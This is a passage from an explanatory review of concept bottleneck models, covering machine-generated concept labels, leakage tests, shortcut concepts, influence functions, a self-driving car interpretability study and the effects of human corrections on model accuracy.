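Accuracy figures for concepts are only as reliable as the labels they are based on. Many recent CBMs get those labels from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as CLIP. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares machine labels with reference labels on three datasets. It uses the same list of concepts throughout, so any difference comes from the labelling.

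The quality of the labels varied widely. On bird photographs, the object detector Grounding DINO had an average precision of 97% (the share of the labels it gave that were right) and a recall of 90% (the share of the right labels that it gave), while CLIP had 53% and 58%. On celebrity faces, the best labeller was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with 69% and 67%. On computer-generated images of simple coloured shapes, no labeller had a precision above 32%. Debole and colleagues suspect that these images were too unlike the labellers' training data, since the models can presumably recognise red. A labeller that works well on birds may therefore be useless on X-rays, and a developer needs some human labels to find out.

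CBMs trained on poor labels often still gave good answers. On the shapes, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, a label-free CBM that follows Oikarinen and colleagues' design scored 0.96 out of 1 for its answers but 0.31 for its concepts. A CBM trained on the reference labels scored 0.99 for both. On birds, the two models scored 0.68 and 0.69 for their answers but 0.25 and 0.91 for their concepts. The concept score is an area under a curve, and guessing normally gives 0.5. Averages as low as 0.31 and 0.25 are therefore odd, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the exact values.

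Debole and colleagues also devised a leakage test that doesn't require estimating mutual information. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. Then they train one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's values for the same concepts. Nearly irrelevant concepts shouldn't help much, so the model's values must be leaking if they predict the answer better than the true ones do. They repeat this with one more concept each time, average the gaps that favour the model's values, and scale the result so that the maximum is 1.

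Human labels don't prevent leakage by themselves. On the faces, where the task was to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, the CBM trained on human labels had a leakage score of 0.41, with "big lips" and "bald" apparently contributing the most. One trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored 0.92.

On birds, though, the label-free CBM had an excellent leakage score of 0.01 despite a concept score of only 0.25. The test detects leakage only when the model's concept values predict the answer better than the true values do. True bird attributes already predict the species very well, so a model can have badly wrong concepts and still show no leakage. Debole and colleagues add that published models of this kind often use far longer, machine-generated lists of up to ten thousand concepts. They suspect that a list this long can retain enough information to identify the birds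 even if the individual concepts mean nothing.

### Right answers from unintended concepts

A model can sometimes fit its training data perfectly using concepts that nobody intended. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study this with pairs of handwritten digits. The model has to decide whether the sum of the two digits is odd, and the intended concepts are the digits themselves. But the model could instead learn only whether each digit is odd or even. It would then treat a 3 and a 7 as the same concept and still get every answer right.

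It gets worse if the training data has a gap. Suppose it contains every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could represent odd as 1 and even as 0, subtract the second value from the first, and answer "odd" when the result is 1:

| Pair | Difference | Model's answer | True answer | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, odd | 0 | Even | Even | Yes |
| Even, even | 0 | Even | Even | Yes |
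| Odd, even | 1 | Odd | Odd | Yes |
| Even, odd | −1 | Even | Odd | No |

Bortolotti and colleagues trained CBMs on data with this gap. With no concept labels, the model scored 0.99 out of 1 on familiar combinations and 0.01 on the missing one. Labelling every digit raised the score on the missing combination only to 0.40, because the label predictor could still learn the wrong rule from correct digits. When they also trained the label predictor separately on true digits and answers, that score rose to 0.97.

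When the digits ran from 0 to 4 and the correct rule was built in, the researchers counted 64 ways to get every answer right with the wrong concepts. When the model had to learn the rule as well, there were about 100,000 wrong combinations of concepts and rule. Popular remedies, such as requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, didn't improve the concepts or the rule, though one of them, contrastive learning, did stop the model from merging different digits into one concept. Contrastive learning trains a model to treat altered copies of an image alike.

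They also proved that if a task has no unintended solutions of this sort, then under certain assumptions any model that fits the data perfectly must have learned the intended concepts and rule, apart from trivial changes such as renaming. Predicting the sum, not just whether it is odd, is such a task. Only two zeros add up to 0, which determines the concept for zero, and the other digits follow from there. A CBM trained without concept labels scored 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits.

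Most of these experiments used no concept labels, so they exaggerate the danger for a CBM trained on careful human labels. They are more worrying for models that discover their own concepts, which people name afterwards. Someone might look at a few examples of a variable, see several 7s, and call it "seven" when it means "odd".

### Tying concepts to example pictures

One proposed remedy is to define each concept by example. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) use a segmentation network to cut an image into parts. Their model compares each part with learned example pictures, called prototypes, and gives the part the concepts of the most similar prototype. A person can read the prototypes as a table that lists each picture with its concepts. "Red" then means that some part of the image looks like a prototype listed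 as red.

This is useful only if a prototype's picture shows all the information the prototype carries. To ensure that, the model turns each prototype into a picture, encodes the picture again, and uses only the re-encoded version. Halfway through training, the researchers also replace each prototype with the closest real image part from the training data, so that people don't have to interpret blurry pictures. Each concept value passed to the label predictor is either zero or one.

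Colamonaco and colleagues then deliberately added errors to the concept labels of a digit dataset, so that some prototypes were wrong, for example a picture of a 1 listed as a 5. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their entries in the table instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. This is an advantage over an ordinary CBM, which has no table to correct.

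Accuracy fell only slightly. On faces, concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary CBM, and on birds the two were level. But for the birds, the researchers treated the whole photograph as a single part, so each prototype is an entire bird and people can't tell from the table whether "black wing" comes from the wing. A 1 listed as a 5 is also among the easiest errors to spot. The evidence that people can verify the concepts consists of example rows in which the match is obvious. A test of whether people catch subtle mismatches would be more convincing. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but also gives people more rows to read.

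### Checks to run before diagnosing a fault

Most of these checks need no special type of model, and they have different blind spots, so it makes sense to run several.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each concept with human labels on new images | Misread concepts and bad machine labels | Leakage in the decimals of an accurate concept |
| Set concepts to their true values and see which answers get worse | Leakage that the label predictor relies on, as with "has wings" | Spurious information in a residual, which the edit leaves alone |
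| Calculate a leakage score | Extra information about the answer or about other concepts | Models that bypass their concepts, and concepts that are wrong but uninformative |
| Cover the relevant part of the image and see whether the concept value changes | Concepts that the model reads from somewhere else | Concepts that respond to the right place but the wrong property, such as wing shape instead of colour |
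| Test unusual combinations, such as black wings with a white tail | Concepts that stand in for one another, and rules that work only on familiar cases | Combinations that nobody thought to collect |

The second check works best when it is run separately for each class. Correcting "has wings" makes the model's answers worse for land birds but doesn't change them for seabirds, so an average over all birds could hide the damage. The covering test also needs care, because the model's training images didn't include grey rectangles over wings, and that alone may change the concept value.

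Most of the checks also require true concept values for at least some test images. A developer who took the labels from CLIP doesn't have any, and comparing the model with more CLIP labels would only measure how closely it matches CLIP, including its mistakes. Somebody still has to label a test sample by hand, though it can be much smaller than a training set.

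## Finding the fault, and whether people find it better with concepts

Once a developer trusts the concept names, the search for a fault starts with the model's wrong answers. A single wrong answer may come from a blurred photograph or a labeling error, so it is better to collect every failure on data kept out of training. The developer can then look for an error slice, a group of similar cases that the model gets wrong unusually often, such as waterbirds on land. The next step is to work out which concept is involved, and whether the model detected it incorrectly, gave it the wrong weight or lacked it.

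### Which concept to suspect first

When the label predictor is a weighted sum, a concept's contribution to an answer is its value multiplied by its weight. Ranking concepts by contribution is the obvious way to look for a fault, but it can miss the concept that caused the error. The toy bird classifier computes 2 × webbed feet + 3 × sea background − 2.5, so a waterbird on land gets 2 points from its feet and none from the sea. "Sea background" ranks last, even though the model's reliance on it caused the error. For a landbird at sea, the same concept contributes 3 points and ranks first. A developer who looked only at waterbirds on land could easily blame the webbed feet.

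*Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) suggests sorting concepts by the size of their weights to decide which to correct first. In the toy model, this puts the sea first for both groups of failures. But weights are comparable only when the concepts share a scale. For example, beak length measured in millimetres needs a tenth of the weight it would need in centimetres.

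Another option is to change each concept and see how far the answer moves. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use this idea in an automatic search for error slices. For each misclassified image, they give every concept the score

(1 − ĉ) × D₀ + ĉ × D₁

where ĉ is the model's probability that the concept is present. D₀ measures how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers shift when the concept value becomes 0, and D₁ how much they shift when it becomes 1. They average the scores over the failures in each true class and keep the top few concepts.

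Konforti and colleagues then cluster the failures by how confident the model was about those concepts, favoring clusters whose images share the same true concept values and the same predicted ones. One cluster might hold gulls photographed from behind, all with webbed feet that the model missed. There may be too many clusters to read, so they rank them, putting those with consistent wrong answers and similar concept values first and penalizing very small ones. They report that this recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods, which typically group failures by an ordinary network's internal values and use a separate language model to describe each group.

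However, a concept scores zero when the model is certain that it is absent. In that case ĉ is 0, so D₀ compares the answer with itself and the formula multiplies D₁ by zero. The toy classifier is always certain about both of its concepts, so both score zero on every failure. A concept that a real model misreads with great confidence would also score close to zero.

Konforti and colleagues also reason that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions, because the answers depend on them. The waterbird on land is a counterexample, since the model predicts both concepts correctly and still gets the answer wrong. A slice helps a developer decide where to look, but someone still has to identify the kind of fault.

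### Misread, wrongly weighted or missing

Bontempelli and colleagues propose a three-step scheme for this decision. First, the developer asks whether the model has enough good concepts to get this case right, meaning concepts that are meaningful, easy to interpret and roughly independent of one another. If it does, the second step is to correct the weights. If not, the third step is to correct the concepts themselves. After each round of corrections, the developer retrains the model and picks another case. They proposed the scheme without experiments and wrote that a thorough validation was "currently underway".

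A developer who has the true concept values for the failed cases can turn the first step into a series of tests:

| Test | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model's concept values with the true ones | The answers become right | The model misreads a concept |
| Refit the weights using true concept values | The answers become right | The weights are wrong |
| Look for cases with the same true concept values but different right answers | There are some | A concept is missing |

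Replacing the values doesn't help with a waterbird on land, because the values were already correct. Refitting the weights helps if the data includes enough waterbirds on land. Refitting on data with the original bias may produce weights as bad as the old ones.

Now suppose somebody adds herons, which are waterbirds without webbed feet. A heron on land and a sparrow on land both have a 0 for "webbed feet" and for "sea background", so they get the same score whatever the weights are. The model needs another concept, such as "long legs", to tell them apart.

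Concept leakage can spoil the first of these tests, as with "has wings", and the second can fail even when no concept is missing. For example, two digits determine whether their sum is odd, but no weighted sum of "first digit is odd" and "second digit is odd" is high when exactly one of them is true and low otherwise, so the label predictor would have to be more complicated. Bontempelli and colleagues list insufficient capacity among the bugs that no correction from a person can fix, along with badly chosen training settings and training that never converged. They also note that other biases don't show up in explanations of individual decisions.

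A person also has to understand what a concept responds to before judging its weight. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that example pictures alone may not make this clear. An ordinary network usually computes the concept, so any further explanation of it has to be post-hoc.

The second step has a trap as well. Suppose half the images in a class contain a green circle and half a pink triangle, but every training image in the class also happens to contain a yellow square. A model that can store two patches for the class learns the yellow square as patch 1. If a person tells it to stop using patch 1, it can learn the yellow square again as patch 2. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore keep a memory of rejected concepts and add a penalty to the training loss:

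sum of (weight of each current concept)² × (its similarity to a rejected concept)

The penalty applies wherever the yellow square appears. It depends on a good measure of similarity between concepts, which is hard to design. If the measure is how often two concepts are active in the same images, "wheel" and "licence plate" count as similar because both appear on cars. Rejecting one would then discourage the model from using the other.

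### A planted fault in a protein model

The spoiled "aromaticity" concept in the protein language model is one of the few worked examples of this kind of diagnosis. In the healthy version that Ismail and colleagues trained, the concept had high weights for the three aromatic amino acids (phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan). In the spoiled version, all its weights were close to zero, and editing the concept had no effect.

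Near-zero weights alone don't identify the cause, because they would look the same if the model had learned to estimate aromaticity perfectly and the final layer had ignored it. In the three-step scheme, that would call for correcting the weights, whereas a concept the model never learned has to be corrected first. Measuring the error of the concept's predictions on new proteins would distinguish the two cases, and Ismail and colleagues list this among the tools for debugging their model. They didn't need it here because they had caused the fault themselves.

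The researchers could have measured how often people find such a fault unaided by giving biochemists a mix of healthy models and models that each had a different concept spoiled, then counting both the faults they found and the healthy concepts they wrongly blamed. For a fair comparison, a second group would have received only a list of prediction errors for the 718 concepts, which might well have exposed aromaticity just as quickly.

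### Tracing a fault back to the training data

When a model misreads a concept, the cause may be a batch of bad labels. Influence functions are a way to look for them. They estimate how much each training example affected the model's error on a chosen test case, without retraining the model once for every example. The formula is

influence = −(test gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (training gradient)

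A gradient describes how the loss on one example changes as the model's parameters change. The Hessian describes how sharply the total training loss curves, which affects how far the parameters would move if one example were given more weight.

A simple example is a model that learns a single number, the beak length of a species, from four labels of 1, 1, 1 and 5 centimetres, where the 5 is a typing error. If the loss for each label is half the squared error, training settles on the average, which is 2. For a test bird with a 1-centimetre beak, the test gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. The gradient for the wrong label is 2 − 5 = −3, and the Hessian is 4 because each label adds 1. The influence of the wrong label is therefore −1 × ¼ × (−3) = 0.75, while each correct label has an influence of −0.25. Only the typing error has a positive influence, which means that giving it more weight would increase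 the test error.

The same arithmetic estimates the effect of deleting the incorrect label. It predicts that the learned beak length would fall from 2 to 1.25, but retraining on the other three labels gives exactly 1. The estimated drop is too small because deleting a label also changes the Hessian. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate the concept predictor that training without erroneous concept labels would produce, and bounds this kind of gap between the estimate and a retrained model.

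Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, applied influence functions to CBMs that rate restaurant reviews from one to five stars. They built the CBMs on five language models, the largest with about three billion parameters, and used a dataset with 13 concepts and 1,755 training reviews. They gave 100 random reviews an obviously wrong label, which lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Then they reset the weight of those reviews to zero, so that they no longer counted. Accuracy returned to within 0.13 points of its original level in all five models. In the best model, built on Llama 3.2, accuracy went from 84.35% to 82.27% and back to 84.32%. A smaller test on another set of reviews showed the same pattern.

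Sun and colleagues conclude that influence functions "can accurately identify misleading samples". The experiment doesn't support this, because they already knew which 100 labels they had spoiled. It shows only that bad labels do less harm when a developer ignores them. They don't report how many of the 100 would have appeared near the top of a ranking by influence. A random list of 100 reviews would contain about six of them. An influence ranking should find more than that, and more than a simpler method would, such as rereading the reviews that the model fits worst.

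Their other results are also hard to interpret as debugging. When they altered the most harmful concept, its influence score went from −5.67 to −3.21 (negative means harmful), but they don't report whether the ratings became more accurate. They also looked up the most influential training review for each of three test reviews. For a complaint about salty pasta and overcooked steak, it was a complaint about oversalted risotto and dry chicken. The match is sensible, but an ordinary search for similar text would probably have found it too.

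Researchers are also trying to trace the behaviour of finished language models back to their training data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept instead of a single test case. Its approximations ran over 20 times faster than standard influence functions and did at least as well, except when the data changed substantially.

### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

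In these examples, researchers diagnosed their own models. An unusually realistic test of whether concepts help other people took place in a self-driving car. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi company, built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) and published the results in *Nature* in September 2026.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how researchers inserted a module into the middle of an existing planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path. The module predicts concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use them when it chooses a path. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled driving scenes, and also trained it to mimic the original planner's decisions. Motional's Momchil Tomov, one of the paper's two senior authors, says the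 change reduces driving performance by less than 1%. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes benchmarks against leading driving algorithms.

On a private track, a safety driver sat behind the wheel while a screen displayed the concepts. In one case the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped. According to Tomov, the screen showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Removing the cone refuted the driver's theory without using the concepts. The screen provided a better theory, which helps when there are many other objects the driver might have tried removing next.

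In another case, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver concluded that the planner had responded to the cyclist. The concepts indicated that an emergency braking system had stopped the car and that the planner's own path would have led to a collision. After seeing this, the driver was more cautious around the cyclist. Correct behaviour can hide a fault like this one, which would have been dangerous for anyone who relied on the planner alone.

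The two accounts differ on what the fault was. MIT News attributes it to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", whereas Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on that. An engineer would need to know which is right, because a concept the model fails to detect needs a different repair from one it detects but doesn't use.

The team also ran larger online studies using situations recorded on the roads of Las Vegas. MIT News reports that people who saw the explanations were significantly better at predicting what the car would do, though it doesn't give the size of the improvement. The studies support the claim that concepts help people predict a car's behavior, which is useful to a safety driver deciding when to take over. But someone can learn that a car will stop in a certain place without learning how to change the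 model so that it keeps driving.

There is less evidence of repair. Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers "ultimately resolve the car's quirk" with the phantom vehicle, but doesn't describe what they changed or how the car then behaved on new drives. The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so it probably had more faults to find than a finished product would.

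The wrapper complicates the diagnosis because CW-Net learns to imitate the original planner, and two planners can brake at the same moments for different reasons. If its concepts reveal a phantom vehicle, the fault may be in the original planner or in the part that the researchers added. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a similar wrapper with extra training terms that compare its output before and after a single concept is changed, to make the concepts drive the output. Even then, the measured effects apply only to the wrapped model.

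### Noticing when the model is wrong

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested more directly whether concepts help people catch mistakes. In two online studies, 705 participants each classified ten items without being told whether their answers were right. One study used legitimate and fraudulent emails, and the other used photographs of two species of sparrow. Some participants had no help. Others saw the model's answer alone, with six concepts, or with six concepts that they could switch on and off. The model was wrong about two of the ten items.

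On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. This is the study's clearest evidence that concepts help people notice errors, but it is fragile. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Another group saw the same information and could also edit the concepts, yet didn't do significantly better than people who saw only the answer. And since the model was usually right, the improvement barely affected overall accuracy, which was 83% with concepts and 81% without.

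The sparrow results look better at first. Participants found the task less familiar, and the concepts, such as "striped chest", were easier to check than an email's "operational tone". People with concepts did significantly better than people with no help, while people who saw only the model's answer did not. But almost all of that gain came from birds that the model had classified correctly. Bogani and colleagues report accuracy for all the birds and for those the model got right, so it is possible to work out roughly how people did on the rest:

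| Help from the model | All birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures could be off by about five points because of rounding. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, and they come from only two birds per person. Still, there is no sign here that seeing the concepts made people better at catching the model's mistakes than they would have been alone. The concepts may have made the model's answers more persuasive, including the wrong ones.

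People who could edit the concepts mostly edited the right ones. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had misread and 5% of those it had read correctly. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. These rates measure fault-finding more directly than the final answers do. Participants left two-thirds of the misread sparrow concepts unchanged, even though Bogani and colleagues had limited the model to six concepts and chosen photographs in which all six were clearly visible.

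Part of the reason is that over a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the editing group's accuracy on sparrows rises from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. On the birds that the model got wrong, it rises from 60% to 65%. These comparisons are weaker than the others because participants chose whether to edit, and those who did may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference with emails, so carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The email result supports their argument a little, but care may help more when the concepts are easy to see.

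Using the concepts also seems to have lowered people's opinion of the model. In both studies, participants who had edited concepts rated it lower than the answer-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice, although overall trust did not differ significantly. This could be good for debugging, because someone who has just seen a model miss a striped chest has reason to check its next answer.

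Earlier studies don't settle the matter. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people played blackjack with help from a CBM. It found some benefit from editing concepts, particularly when the model was less accurate, but each group had only 13 people. A second experiment, with dermatology experts, used realistic images but had no group that saw only the model's answer, so it couldn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of having any help.

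None of these participants had to find a fault in the model. In the sparrow study, coloured boxes showed whether the model had detected each concept, and people could learn how much a concept mattered only by switching it and seeing whether the answer changed. They could have noticed this way that the model had missed a striped chest. A concept that the model detected correctly but weighted too heavily, like the sea behind a waterbird, would have been much harder to spot, because every box would have been right.

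## Correcting a single prediction

Once someone finds a concept the model has misread, the quickest remedy is to overwrite it. In this procedure, called a concept intervention, the person supplies a new value for the concept and the label predictor recomputes the answer, keeping the model's own values for all the other concepts. The model doesn't need retraining, so the new answer appears immediately.

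Koh and colleagues expected this to help most where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer. Many people who can't name a bird's species can still see the colour of its wings. The researchers also had medicine in mind, where a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact in the X-ray could correct the bone spur value and check whether the severity grade changes.

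### The first tests, on knees and birds

In the original experiments, Koh and colleagues simulated radiologists and birdwatchers by looking up the true concept values in their datasets. For the knee X-rays, they used held-out data to put the ten concepts in a fixed order, then corrected them in that order for every image. Correcting just two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from a little over 0.4 to about 0.3.

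The independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what a correction supplies.

Corrections helped less when the label predictor was a weighted sum instead of a small neural network, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. This result puzzled the researchers. It is also inconvenient for debugging, because a weighted sum is much easier to read.

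Correcting the bird models was more complicated. In the sequential and joint models, the label predictor receives raw scores, not probabilities, so no particular number means "true". Koh and colleagues set a concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores if it was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who looks at a wing can report its colour without answering a separate question about each possible colour. The models started with error rates between 19.9% and 24.3%. These fell substantially, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of concepts, partly because they chose the groups at random.

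The bird results also make correction look more effective than it is on some other data, because the concept labels describe the species and correcting all of them nearly reveals the answer. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that correcting every concept reduced the error on birds to zero but left about 29% of answers wrong on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs.

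*Measuring What Matters* includes a bird test in which each photograph has its own labels. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% in a single training run on 25 species. Koh and colleagues corrected only concepts that were visible in the photograph, and they described their results as optimistic because real experts make mistakes.

### Which concept to correct first

An expert won't want to check all 112 concepts for every bird, so the order of checking matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for scoring the concepts. Under each rule, the expert corrects the highest-scoring concept first.

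The toy bird classifier shows how the rules differ. Its score is 2 × webbed feet + 3 × sea background − 2.5. Suppose the concept values can now range from 0 to 1, and the picture shows a waterbird on land with reeds in front of its feet. The model predicts 0.1 for "webbed feet" (the true value is 1) and 0.4 for "sea background" (the true value is 0). The score is 0.2 + 1.2 − 2.5 = −1.1, so the model wrongly answers "landbird".

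| Rule | How it scores a concept | Webbed feet | Sea background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1 divided by the distance between the model's value and 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Contribution | Size of the value times its weight | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected change | Average shift in the answer's probabilities if the value became 0 or 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Concept loss | Distance between the model's value and the true one | 0.9 | 0.4 |

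The expected-change rule uses the same formula as Konforti and colleagues' search for error slices. The figures given here for the rule are calculated on the assumption that a logistic function turns the score into a probability.

The uncertainty, contribution and expected-change rules all select the sea for correction. Setting it to its true value of 0 lowers the score to −2.3, even further from the right answer. Only the concept-loss rule selects the feet, and correcting them raises the score to 0.7. But nobody can use that rule in practice, because it requires the true values that the person is supposed to supply. Shin and colleagues included it to show how much room there is for improvement. The usable rules rely on the model's estimates, so they can easily miss a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

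They are still much better than choosing at random. On birds, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 in order of uncertainty. On the skin photographs, expected change was the best usable rule, though its advantage over random order was smaller. Expected change requires 226 runs of the label predictor for a model with 112 concepts, but this computation is minor compared with an expert's time. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images also worked better than giving every image the same number, since difficult images could receive more.

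The rankings didn't carry over reliably. When people corrected whole groups of bird concepts, choosing groups by uncertainty halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups. Random order took 11, and choosing by contribution did no better than random. Another rule favoured corrections that would make the model more certain of its answer. On synthetic data, it was the best usable rule when many classes had similar concepts, but it was worse than random when each class was distinct. Developers should probably test a few rules on their own data before asking experts to follow one.

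Shin and colleagues also found two ways of preparing data that can make a correction harmful. One common way is to set all the wing concepts to 0 if a bird's wing is out of shot. But a black tern with hidden wings still has black wings, so a 0 for "black wing" is false. When Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level.

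The other problem comes from giving every bird of a species the majority's concept labels. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Since the label predictor learned only the majority's values, it may recognise a white-bellied black tern only if the concept value for its underparts is black. A person who corrects that value to white can therefore make a correct prediction wrong.

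### When the person correcting the model makes mistakes

The best current evidence on imperfect corrections comes from *Measuring What Matters*. The researchers generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents, using their own rule about body parts, so they knew every true concept value and could usually trace a failure to its cause. The models received images 32 pixels across and, in the main tests, estimated seven concepts, such as whether the robot had knees.

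They compared a perfect corrector, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which saw a sharper version of the picture. To save effort, they made a correction only if the model's own probabilities implied more than a 20% chance that it would change the answer. The table shows a plain CBM's accuracy after at most one correction per robot.

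| Setting | No corrections | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types equally common | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| One type rare | 83.9% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 84.7% |

The gains in the second row are less impressive than they look because 87.5% of the robots in that setting were Glorps. Always answering "Glorp" would have beaten both the uncorrected CBM and the one corrected by the language model, and the expert's corrections raised the score only slightly above that baseline, to 89.8%. In the balanced setting, an ordinary network without concepts scored 88%. The CBM clearly beat that with the perfect corrector but only about matched it with the expert.

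Allowing more corrections sometimes lowered accuracy. In the balanced setting, accuracy with the expert's help fell from 88.6% when the expert could correct at most one value to 86.0% when the expert could correct all of them. An expert who is wrong a fifth of the time will replace some of the model's correct values with wrong ones.

The language model was also right about roughly 80% of the concepts, yet it was far less helpful than the expert. Its errors were concentrated on the knees, where it did no better than chance. The CBM's own knee detector did no better, so knees were the concept that most needed correcting. When the researchers gave the language model the expert's answers about knees and left its other answers alone, accuracy in the balanced setting rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Giving the expert the language model's answers about knees lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 84.0%.

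So a corrector's average accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, because it has to be right about the concepts the model tends to get wrong. This could be a problem for automated correction, since both systems may misread a small or blurry feature. The comparison probably overstates how useful a human corrector would be, though. Real experts make more errors on some concepts than on others, and they may well find the same features difficult.

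A perfect corrector can't help with a concept that isn't on the list. In another version of the test, the researchers replaced the general concept of foot shape with six specific kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had a kind that wasn't among the six. Even after perfect corrections to every listed concept, the CBM scored 85.7%, below the ordinary network.

They also measured the effort involved, using a model that checks whether Sudoku boards are valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and passes a board to a person when it isn't confident enough of its answer. The researchers defined the work saved as

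share of boards the model answers − average share of concepts a person checks

With a target of 99% accuracy on the boards it answered, the CBM answered 79.8% of boards without help. When a person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, it answered 84.0% and saved 81.9% of the work. Checking all 27 concepts raised the share answered to 88.5% but reduced the work saved to 74.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. An ordinary network could answer only 2.6% of boards at the same standard, which is a larger difference. It had just 600 boards to learn the whole task from, whereas the CBM also had 27 concept labels for each board.

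### Models that respond badly to true corrections

Some designs benefit much less than a plain CBM from being told the truth. The benchmark compared four designs in the setting where one type of robot was rare, using perfect corrections:

| Design | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
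| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

ProbCBM answered "Glorp" for every robot, and correcting a single concept almost never changed its answer. The model represents each concept with a vector, and when someone corrects a concept, it swaps in a stored vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits these stored vectors to match the concept detector. The robot's type depended on three concepts, and the detector was no better than chance on two of them. So for those two concepts, the "present" and "absent" vectors were nearly identical, and changing one to the other gave the label predictor almost no new information.

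CEM also uses vectors, but its training includes random corrections and optimises the vectors to lead to the right answer. A plain CBM avoids the problem because its label predictor was trained on the true concept values. Both models can use a correction even when the detector can't recognise the concept.

ECBM got worse for a different reason. It predicts directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, then switches to predicting from its concept values. The first correction therefore replaces a fairly good prediction with one based on a single true value and several unreliable estimates. The new prediction is better than the original only after enough corrections.

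Corrections can also lower accuracy when the concept labels come from another model. A label-free CBM based on Oikarinen and colleagues' design scored 71.9% on the balanced robots. Perfect corrections lowered this to 60.8% when at most one concept was corrected and to 53.6% when all of them were. The researchers then replaced the model's concept scores with its own answers, rounded to present or absent. On the robots they edited, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the model's own answers and by 14.7 with the true ones. Most of the drop therefore came from overwriting the exact scores, which carried extra information through concept leakage.

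Real images gave a similar result. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven concepts, a CBM trained on clinicians' labels rose from 69.0% to 72.5% after at most one correction and to 83.8% after up to five. A label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to 62.4% after at most one correction.

Zhang and colleagues tested corrections on bird images with their own model, SL-CBM, and two other designs, one of them a post-hoc CBM. They used several of Shin and colleagues' selection rules. Only SL-CBM became more accurate, while the other two got worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that corrections can be harmful when a model hasn't learned its concepts faithfully. SL-CBM predicted concepts best, with 83.7% accuracy compared with 69.4% and 59.2% for the others. But the experiment doesn't show that SL-CBM's better localisation explains the difference in results. A post-hoc CBM's concept values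 can be on a different scale from the zeros and ones that replace them, and that mismatch alone might make its label predictor less accurate.

Given these results, it is worth checking, before relying on corrections, whether accuracy falls when the model's own answers are rounded and fed back in. If it does, even a perfect expert's corrections will have to make up for that loss before they improve accuracy overall.

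### Nudging a concept, and a missing barbershop sign

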